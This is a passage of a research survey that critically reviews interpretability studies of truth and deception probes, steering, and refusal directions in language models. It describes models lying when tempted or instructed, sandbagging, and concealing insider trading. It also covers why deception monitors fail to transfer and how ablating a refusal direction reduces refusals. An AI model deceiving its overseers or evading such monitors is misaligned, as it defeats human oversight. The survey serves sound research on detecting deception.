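Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which models lie to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading. These probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types.

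The probe that scored 0.28 may still have detected something relevant, because reversing its output would give 0.72. In its training data, true statements counted as lies, so it seems to have learned ordinary truth partly in reverse. The score of 0.55 is odder because, on the inverted labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would score 0 and a perfect detector of what the user expects would score 1. The probes' score was close to neither, so the instruction to play a dishonest person seems to have disrupted whatever they normally detect.

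Another possible explanation for the sycophancy result is that the model sometimes deferred to the user instead of lying, in which case it might represent its new answer as true. The user claimed to be, for example, a professor of physics at Stanford, and the model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, less often when it had been confident. Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the cases in which the original answer was correct, and the result was about the same. This makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation, but the user could still have persuaded the model that its correct answer was wrong.

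### Why failed transfer proves little

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each one as the best individual probe. They argue that a general direction therefore exists, and that probes trained on one domain had failed to find it.

The first half of their case is sound, because two domains can share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. Suppose that truth moves activations by (1, 1) in one domain and by (1, −1) in another. Their dot product is 0, so a difference-of-means probe from either domain does no better than chance in the other. But the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements in both. Ordinary and negated statements are a real example, with t_G as the shared direction.

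But whether the domains share anything here depends on the choice of axes. If the axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each domain has its own truth axis, and (1, 0) lies halfway between them. A probe trained on both domains would find (1, 0) in either case. With thousands of dimensions and only about ten datasets, a sum of unrelated directions could easily work on all of them, so the joint probe's success is weak evidence that the network uses a single representation of truth.

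A domain not used in training gives a better test, because there is no reason to expect a sum of unrelated directions to work there. The general direction of Bürger and colleagues passed this test on statements in German, sentences with "and" or "or", and lies in role-play. The five-type probes also pass it when they work on insider trading. Only the probes that had not been trained on sycophantic lying failed on it. These results are good evidence for a shared direction across many plain statements of fact, but not for one that also covers sycophancy.

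### Comparing probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, even though definitional and empirical probes had a cosine similarity near 0. Some researchers have argued for separate kinds of truth because truth probes from different tasks are almost orthogonal, but this result shows that such evidence can be misleading.

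Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. In these experiments, they had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions barely affect its output, yet they count fully towards the cosine. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For two probes w_A and w_B, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

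where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so they look almost opposite. If the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. It is this high because nearly all the variation in both probes' outputs comes from the first entry.

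Over all pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). The high R² is not very surprising, because the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores closely match it must also be accurate. Ying and colleagues got similar fits (at least 0.95) with artificial data unrelated to truth. The measure is still useful because it shows that a right angle between two probes is poor evidence of two representations.

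### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

To find general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues used a form of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a probe on all the domains, ablated its direction from every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gives a series of orthogonal directions. The first ranged in accuracy from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few were also accurate across domains. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained probes on single domains. Most of the resulting directions worked well in their own domain and were near chance elsewhere.

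The number of directions that INLP finds can exceed the number of truth features. In the earlier example, the activations are (1 + n, n) for honest texts and (−1 + n, n) for dishonest ones, where n is unrelated variation and the best probe points along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (0.5 + n, 0.5 + n) and (−0.5 + n, −0.5 + n), which still differ on average. A second probe would therefore find a second "honesty direction", although honesty changes only the first entry. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP doesn't erase a concept completely, and use it because it produces many accurate directions.

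The specific directions could also reflect how the researchers made the datasets. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the five types, including the false ones. If it tended to invent false facts about fiction in a particular way, such as by changing a character's name, a direction could detect that pattern and fail on every other dataset.

A second method, LEACE, changes activations as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to predict the label. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained their probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, so they did not depend on the erased information. But they transferred to some domains and failed on others, and where they failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information belonged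 to groups of three to six domains. That suggests several representations of truth, each shared by some domains, more than a single direction with exceptions. The fitted model assumes that a probe's success is a simple sum of the information that two domains share, which nobody has checked independently.

### Directions that a probe can read but the model may not use

Levinstein and Herrmann describe an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices accurately by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. A probe may likewise extract the truth from activations although the model doesn't use it in that form. Levinstein and Herrmann follow the philosopher Harding in counting a pattern as a representation only if the system uses it.

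Marks and Tegmark had already found that two probes can be about equally accurate while their directions differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output. They shifted the activations of false statements along each probe's truth direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the statements true as confidently as it does true statements. In Llama 2 13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for the difference of means, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the test statements.

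Ying and colleagues compared general and specific directions in Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

before and after steering. The specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, while the general one lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. These effects are small, and they mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured.

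The general direction moved the answers the wrong way by slightly more than the specific directions moved them the right way, so it was not quite "causally idle", as it is sometimes described. It didn't have the effect one would expect from the label "truth". Ying and colleagues point out that the test favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from factual datasets like the one used for testing. The general direction had to cover sycophancy too, and the specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

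They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones and that only the specific ones may drive the model's output. This can't be true of the directions they tested, because the erasure put each specific direction at right angles to the general one. It could still be true of the underlying features, because INLP may have divided them up differently. Such a blend would be useful for monitoring but fragile, because further training could change how the model produces a falsehood without preserving the pattern that the monitor detects.

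### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by further training (post-training). Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the four types of truth other than ethics were worse at detecting sycophantic lying in the chat versions of two Llama models than in the base versions. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 for Llama 70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama 8B. The directions of the probes also became less similar. Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

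Post-training therefore seems to move the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The reverse is at least as plausible, since training that rewards agreement could teach models to defer to users, which would then change the geometry. Either way, researchers who validate a lie detector on a base model should test it again on the chat model.

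### Instructions and harder statements

Even for plain factual statements, the truth direction depends on what the model has been asked to do. Poulis and colleagues gave four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters either a bare statement or the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes for simple facts were almost at right angles between the two prompts. The ordinary cosine used to measure this angle can mislead, but transfer between the prompts also fell sharply at some layers. Probes trained with differently worded requests to judge a statement were much more alike. Asking for a judgement also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

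The layer at which linear probes can detect truth also depends on the kind of statement. Probes were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers for statements about where cities are, but for arithmetic they became accurate only in later layers, presumably because the model had to compute the answer first.

Probes failed more seriously on harder statements. Judging a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, requires only counting and recalling facts that the model knows individually. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues suggest that such difficulty may explain why *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found weaker transfer to general question answering than to simple logical variations of a statement.

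The experiments did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of these failures may come from the models' mistakes rather than from how they represent truth. A model that has miscounted the German cities may represent the false statement as true, and a probe that read this representation perfectly would still give the wrong answer.

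## Does deception have a single internal signature?

A truth probe can't show that a model is deceiving its user, because the model may be honestly mistaken or may mislead with statements that are all true. Researchers have therefore trained probes on deception itself. If all deception left the same pattern in a model's activations, a probe trained on one kind should detect every other kind. If the kinds had nothing in common, the probe should do no better than chance on the others. Most results fall between these extremes, and a probe can also succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to deception.

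### Learning from instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used simple facts from *Representation Engineering*. As in that earlier work, each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Llama 3.3 70B processed each fact as if it were its own answer, and the researchers trained a logistic regression to identify which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training text might therefore include "The blue whale is the..." but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest".

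Strictly speaking, these training data contain no lies, since the same words follow both instructions. The probe still worked, with an AUROC above 0.96, in scenarios where the model did deceive, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities) or concealing insider trading. We would expect this kind of transfer if deception had a single signature.

The probe is less impressive when it has to flag deceptive answers using a fixed threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a replication that found an error in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. This error should not affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

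The probe also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers. The training prompts and insider trading may therefore share something broader than deception, perhaps that the model is playing a part.

### Four hypotheses about Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four hypotheses on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Deception might be represented by a single direction, or by a subspace in which different kinds of lie have different directions. It might also form a cone, a set of directions whose opposites don't count as deception. Finally, probes might only detect entropy, meaning how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are.

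The results gave little support to the last hypothesis. The correlation between probe scores and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and removing everything that varied with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar tested the others with three datasets. The first had factual questions, answered honestly or with deliberate falsehoods as the prompt instructed. The second had role-play with deceptive characters, and the third had answers that contradicted an estimate of the model's own belief. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on new examples from its own dataset. For the largest model, the table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one dataset (rows) and tested on each of the three (columns).

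| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Probes that detected only a single signature of deception could not produce this table. But unrelated signatures would give scores near 0.5, and two of these scores are far below that. Reversing the probe that scored 0.147 would give 0.853, so it separates the honest and dishonest answers in the other dataset well, but mistakes one for the other. A property that accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other would produce this result. For example, if the lies were shorter than the honest answers in one dataset and longer in the other, a probe that learned to use length in the first would get the second backwards.

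The same transfer, from factual questions to contradicted beliefs, scored 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model. It seems more likely that the models' style of answering changed between two sizes of one model family than that the geometry of deception reversed. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception move further apart as models grow, but the table seems to me better evidence that the probes picked up patterns specific to particular datasets.

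Kumar also checked whether the probes failed because they came from the wrong layer. Retraining them at the best layer for the test dataset slightly lowered average AUROC. However, the starting averages in this check (0.711 and 0.602 for the two largest models) don't match the transfer tables, which average about 0.58 and 0.42 off the diagonal. The conclusion may be right, but somebody should recalculate the averages.

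### One direction from many components

Kumar's other argument against a single direction uses principal components. A probe limited to the first principal component of the activations scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on factual questions, depending on the model. With five components, the probe scored above 0.90 on every model, and with 50 it scored above 0.99. Kumar considers this decisive evidence against a single direction.

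It isn't one. A logistic probe on k components u1, ..., uk gives each a weight and adds up the results:

c1(u1·h) + ... + ck(uk·h) = (c1u1 + ... + ckuk)·h.

The right-hand side is a projection onto a single vector. So the probe with 50 components uses a single direction, and it works almost perfectly. The low score with one component shows only that activations vary most along a different direction.

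There was no reason to expect the first principal component to be the direction that best separates honest from dishonest texts. In the earlier example, honest texts give (1 + n, n) and dishonest ones give (−1 + n, n). If the unrelated variation n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the first principal component points almost exactly along (1, 1). Along that direction, the variation from n is much larger than the difference between the two groups, so the AUROC is about 0.53. The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly.

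Kumar also counted how many principal components of the differences between honest and dishonest activations were larger than chance would produce. There were none for any model or dataset, and Kumar infers that deception consists of many weak features without a coherent subspace. But Kumar computed the chance baseline by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. If a flip reverses a whole difference vector d, it can't change the products of its entries, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, and PCA works from those products. Subtracting the average first shrinks the real components relative to the baseline, because it removes the part that all the real differences share but hardly anything from the flipped data. The real components could then almost never exceed the baseline, even if deception did have a coherent subspace. So this test can't support Kumar's inference or distinguish a subspace from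 a cone.

### The lie or the prompt?

The Gemma models often gave the right answer even when instructed to answer falsely. It appeared in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers in the factual dataset. The check was crude. For example, an answer that named World War II counted as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". If the probes detected false answers, they should have scored these failed lies lower. But in the two models that Kumar checked, AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for both successful and failed lies.

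Kumar accepts that the probes may simply recognise a deceptive prompt. Or they may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, which would be useful to a monitor. These data can't distinguish the two explanations, because every dishonest example came with a deceptive prompt.

The same problem affects the boldest recent claim for a single signature. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes that a model that knowingly lies is in conflict with its own knowledge, and that this conflict makes its activations more complicated. To measure this, Nyoma stacks the activations for all the tokens of a text into a matrix and computes its singular values σ1, σ2, ..., which record how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from most to least. The residual rank is

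1 − (σ1 + ... + σ8)/(σ1 + σ2 + ...),

the share left after the eight strongest. In three small chat models, lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers to the same question in every pair. A linear probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history perfectly.

However, each of those subjects had only 12 facts. All the lies followed one template about a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

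Residual rank also depends on text length. A ten-token text has at most ten singular values, so at most two remain after the first eight, and two extra tokens could double that number. Nyoma tried to correct for this in one model by repeatedly adding the word "Note:" to the honest prompts to lengthen them, which shrank the gap by about a quarter. This probably corrects too little, because repeating one word adds little variety. A better comparison used a bluffing game, with a cooperative game of similar length as the control, and residual rank again identified every lie. However, only the lies came with an instruction to mislead, which might also explain the result.

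### Sixteen kinds of deception

To train their probes, Natarajan and colleagues wrote a separate pair of prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception. The kinds came from a 1991 taxonomy of human deception and included white lies, bluffs, evasion, concealment, forgery and partial truth. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets in which Gemma 2 9B had answered honestly or deceptively.

With the prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The highest score came from a game in which the model had to convince a user of something, and the lowest came from questions in which the model had a reason to misstate something it knew. The score on sandbagging was 0.518, far from the result with Llama.

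A single replacement probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on the misstated facts, where a probe trained on giving "the more favorable or convenient answer" scored 0.697. (Reversing the original probe would have given 0.626.)

The average of 0.797 is too high because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the data being reported. The best of sixteen useless probes with independent errors would score about 0.57 on a dataset of 200 examples, and about 0.64 on the smallest dataset here, which had 54. Natarajan and colleagues recognise the problem and ran two further checks. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also made a new test for each kind of deception,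 and the matching probe finished in the top three on 8 of the 16, compared with about three by chance. Targeting therefore works to some extent, but in half of the tests at least three other probes did better than the matching one.

The matching failures suggest that the kinds of deception overlap. The scores of six probes (evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies) had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the 16 names correspond to a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent.

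The groups don't match the meanings of the names very well, though. "Counterfeit" was alone in its group, separate from "forgery", although one prompt asked for fake sources or evidence and the other for fabricated details or evidence. Their honest versions differed more, with one asking for only sources that exist and the other for an admission when a claim can't be verified. Since a probe learns the contrast between two prompts, changing the honest prompt can move the direction even if the kind of lie stays nearly the same.

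The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent and not subject matter. The evidence that they don't detect subject matter is strong, but intent is one possible explanation, because probes that responded only to the wording of an instruction would also depend heavily on the prompts.

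### Would a more flexible probe find it?

Deception may have a single signature that a linear probe can't detect, because a lie is a mismatch between belief and statement. Let b be 1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it believes the opposite, and let s be 1 or −1 for what it asserts. The product bs is then 1 for a sincere statement and −1 for a lie. If all four combinations of b and s are equally common, no weighted sum of b and s can separate lies from sincere statements, but their product does. A network that represented b and s along separate directions but never computed their product would contain the information needed to detect a lie without having a direction for lying.

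Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, included a probe that can use products of this kind. It adds a quadratic term to the usual score:

f(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b,

where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is here just a constant. They trained it on fabrications and truthful answers, together with standard benchmark examples, and tested it on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies told by open models. In Mistral Small 3.1, the quadratic probe had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Using SAE latents instead of raw activations made little difference in another model.

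This result counts against the idea of a hidden mismatch signal but doesn't rule it out, since the probe may have learned something specific to fabrications. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.75 to 1.00, though they had the advantage of using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer had been deceptive. Probes again transferred poorly between datasets.

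On one dataset, in which the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, logistic regression scored 0.13 to 0.14, meaning its predictions were almost completely backwards. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and such denials in inverse ways. A simpler possibility is that the denials resemble refusals. If the probe had learned to associate cautious wording with honesty, it would score a false "I don't know" as honest and a frank admission of dangerous knowledge as deceptive.

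The best kind of lie to train on depended on the test. At the deeper of the two layers tested, training on fabrications gave the best probe for a game of persuasion, while training on omissions gave the best probe for both datasets about hazardous topics. A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best probe, so variety in the training data wasn't enough when all the tests came from other domains. Joint training had earlier revealed a direction that worked across several kinds of truth, but in that case the training data covered every domain in the test.

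### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of this evidence comes from models that followed an instruction to deceive, but a monitor mainly has to catch lies that a model tells without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed cases, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to make something up or to leave information out. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive. For example, one prompt put the model in charge of a factory's safety logs and said that reporting an injury caused by a faulty guard would lead to heavy fines. The user then asked whether such an injury had happened.

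Probes that only had to separate honest from deceptive answers transferred well in both directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best result for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The spontaneous cases tempted the model to deceive but contained no order to do so, so a probe trained on them can't have learned to recognise such an order. Its success is therefore the best evidence here for a signal shared by both kinds of deception. But the instructed cases were an easy test, and the probe may have relied on wording that false answers have in common.

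Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred well from spontaneous to instructed examples, but poorly in the other direction. Probes trained on spontaneous examples identified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed examples recognised nearly all the honest answers, but they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and labelled many spontaneous lies as honest.

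The spontaneous results suggest that fabrication and omission overlap enough for one probe to detect both but differ enough for another to tell them apart. The instructed probes seem to have learned narrower differences, perhaps between the words "fabrication" and "omission" in their prompts. Luikham measured the angle between the instructed and spontaneous directions for each type, but not between the fabrication and omission directions, so we don't know how similar those two are in this model.

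The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, labeled the spontaneous answers. Its labels matched a human's about 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission, and it sometimes marked only one when an answer contained both.

### Detecting a lie and preventing one

Luikham also steered the model with directions from each setting. The table shows the judge's average deception score, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after subtracting a direction.

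| Prompts | No steering | Minus instructed direction | Minus spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instruction to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instruction to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Random directions had much weaker effects. Adding the directions also made the model more deceptive. For fabrication, the direction from instructed examples had the stronger effect, even on prompts that tempted the model to fabricate without telling it to. So the spontaneous examples were better for detecting deception, but the instructed examples were usually better for controlling it.

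The best token position for finding a direction also differed between probing and steering. Probes worked best on the answer tokens. At the last prompt token, a probe barely predicted which temptations would lead to deception (AUROC 0.604), yet directions found there steered better than those found at the answer tokens. For tempted omissions, subtracting the spontaneous direction found at the prompt token lowered the score to 14.0, while subtracting the one found at the answer tokens left it at 55.2, slightly above the starting point.

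Averaging may explain how a nearly undetectable difference can control behaviour. If deception shifts activations by 0.1 along some direction, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 1, a detector that uses the direction has an AUROC of only about 0.53. Averaging over many prompts can still recover the direction, because the unrelated variation cancels out. Steering then shifts activations along that direction by far more than any single prompt did. If so, steering shows what the model can respond to, but not necessarily what made it deceive.

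Nyoma's experiments detected deception but failed to control it. Adding the deception direction to honest answers produced incoherent text, and subtracting it from lies didn't restore the truth in any of eight attempts.

Steering a model away from deception may not depend on a single direction either. In Luikham's model, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission when taken from the answer tokens, but were almost at right angles when taken from the last prompt token (0.05 and 0.01). Steering with either of the last-prompt-token directions reduced deception. Luikham reported these similarities for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, where the directions may have been closer. If they weren't, at least two quite different directions can steer this model towards honesty.

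### How much do different lies share?

As with truth, a probe can transfer poorly between datasets even when they share a signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this with a role-play dataset from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

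Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to some of the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They chose the components using labelled examples from the test scenario, but still trained the probe only on role-play. With about 15 components, the weaker insider-trading score rose to 0.929 on examples not used to choose them. With about 14, the sandbagging score rose to 0.832. The role-play data contained usable information about both, but the ordinary probe had mixed it with features that didn't transfer.

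This is evidence of overlap, but there is little sign that one small set of components serves all three scenarios. When Yoo and Skapars chose components using all the data from each scenario, they selected 13, 7 and 14, and only five components appeared in more than one selection. Random selections of the same sizes from 100 components would have about 3.5 such repeats on average. The selections may be unstable, though, since different components can do much the same job.

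A second method used no examples from the test scenarios. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged which components described a contrast that might apply elsewhere. The 19 components it chose were used for every test scenario. They raised the score for insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) only from 0.606 to 0.662. Lying in role-play and concealing an illegal trade therefore seem to share many features that a reader can recognise in the texts. Much less of what lying in role-play shares with sandbagging was recognisable there, perhaps because a sandbagging model can deceive just by giving a wrong answer.

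## Can refusal, sycophancy and other traits be taken apart?

Refusal is easier to study than deception because a reader can usually tell whether a model has refused. It also used to look like a good example of a simple unit. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse less often. Researchers have since found many more refusal directions, but these are not necessarily separate components.

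### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They wanted to know whether whole regions of activation space control refusal, and they searched for cones of the form

r = λ1·b1 + λ2·b2 + ... + λN·bN,

where the b's are directions at right angles and no λ is negative. (A negative λ would mix in a direction that works against refusal.) They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

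A single feature could explain part of this result. Suppose refusal depends only on how much of one direction, s, an activation contains, and let u be an irrelevant direction at right angles to s. Then (s + u)/√2 and (s − u)/√2 are also at right angles, and each contains about 0.71 of s. Adding any non-negative mixture of the two also adds some s, which promotes refusal. The same construction works in five dimensions, with about 0.45 of s in each direction. So a five-dimensional cone in which every direction can induce refusal isn't evidence of five mechanisms.

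The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain this way. If b contains only 0.45 of s, ablating b leaves 80% of s in place, so it should have little effect on refusal. Removing the directions in the cones did affect refusal, although the effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew. That there was an effect counts against the simplest single-feature account.

Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles need not act independently. Ablating one refusal direction changed how strongly activations in later layers aligned with another. This can happen at any angle if a later layer computes the activations' component along one direction from their component along the other. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged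 at every layer.

They found several directions that met this standard and still influenced refusal more than random directions did. Intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one. This is the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism. But an optimiser finds any direction the model responds to, including some that may play little part in ordinary refusals.

### Judging a request and refusing it

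A model might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the wording resembles that of harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these causes apart. In a chat, a few fixed markers separate the user's message from the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the message with those at the last marker.

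When a model mistakenly refused a harmless request, its activation at the end of the message resembled those for other harmless requests, but its activation at the last marker resembled those for refused harmful requests. The pattern was reversed when a model answered a harmful request. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness at the end of the message and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

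In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A small cosine is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", steering towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

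This is a good test because both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests in an ordinary conversation. The test also suggests that "refusal" may be too specific a name for the second direction. Steering against that direction tended to produce "Certainly", so it may partly represent negative replies of any kind. Harmfulness may also have separate parts, since its direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did.

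### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes, while others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model couldn't do, or assumed that it had a body. One set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each set, the researchers took the difference of means between prompts the model should decline and benign ones.

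In Gemma 2 9B, directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category averaged above 0.95, so the differences between categories weren't just noise. Yet steering with almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything.

A cosine of 0.5 can explain both findings. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and each direction accounts for a quarter of the other's squared length. But the two can have more than a quarter in common. Suppose the direction for category i is

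v_i = (s + u_i)/√2,

where s is the same for every category, u_i is specific to one, and all of these are at right angles. Only the s parts contribute when we multiply two such directions, so their cosine is 0.5, although half of each direction's squared length is shared. Steering at strength 10 then adds about 7.1 units of s, whatever the category. If s makes the model refuse and u_i only affects the wording, all 11 directions will produce refusals, each in its own style. An average of the 11 would be almost pure s, with a cosine of 0.96.

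The styles of refusal did differ. Joad and colleagues classified 25 refusals per direction. Every refusal Gemma gave with the direction for prompts that treat the model as human cited something it couldn't do. The corresponding directions in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B most often produced refusals that cited safety, so the style doesn't depend only on the category of prompt.

The cosines could also result from the choice of benign prompts, which came from the same pool for ten of the 11 directions. Let m1 and m2 be the average activations for two categories and b the average for benign prompts, so the directions are m1 − b and m2 − b. If m1, m2 and b are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at b is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5. We would therefore get this cosine even if the two categories resembled each other no more than either resembled ordinary requests. The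 directions may share only the absence of whatever the benign prompts had in common.

The similar effects of steering are also weaker evidence than they seem. At the main setting, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones, which left almost no room for the directions to differ. With weaker steering in a Llama model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the direction. Removing the direction for unsafe requests also had less effect on refusals of vague or impossible requests, so those refusals probably rely partly on something else.

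Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for the shared part. For each category, they ranked latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered, and took the top 1,000 of 16,384. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 latents were on all 11 lists. This suggests a large common core, but lists this long may include many latents with a score of zero. If the ranking broke ties in the same order each time, the same irrelevant latents would appear on every list.

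GPT-4 labelled latent 7137 as responding to requests with missing input, to requests for malware and private information, or to requests to translate an attached file, depending on which prompts it was given. Joad and colleagues conclude that the latent's meaning depends on context, but the label may describe only the sample of prompts, as with the neurons in BERT.

### Sycophantic agreement and praise

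Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user or flattery of them, usually at the expense of the truth. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied agreement and flattery separately. In their main experiments, a user suggested an answer to a question that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. They called it sycophantic agreement if the model repeated a false suggestion and genuine agreement if it repeated a true one. Either kind of answer could come with exaggerated praise such as "You are brilliant".

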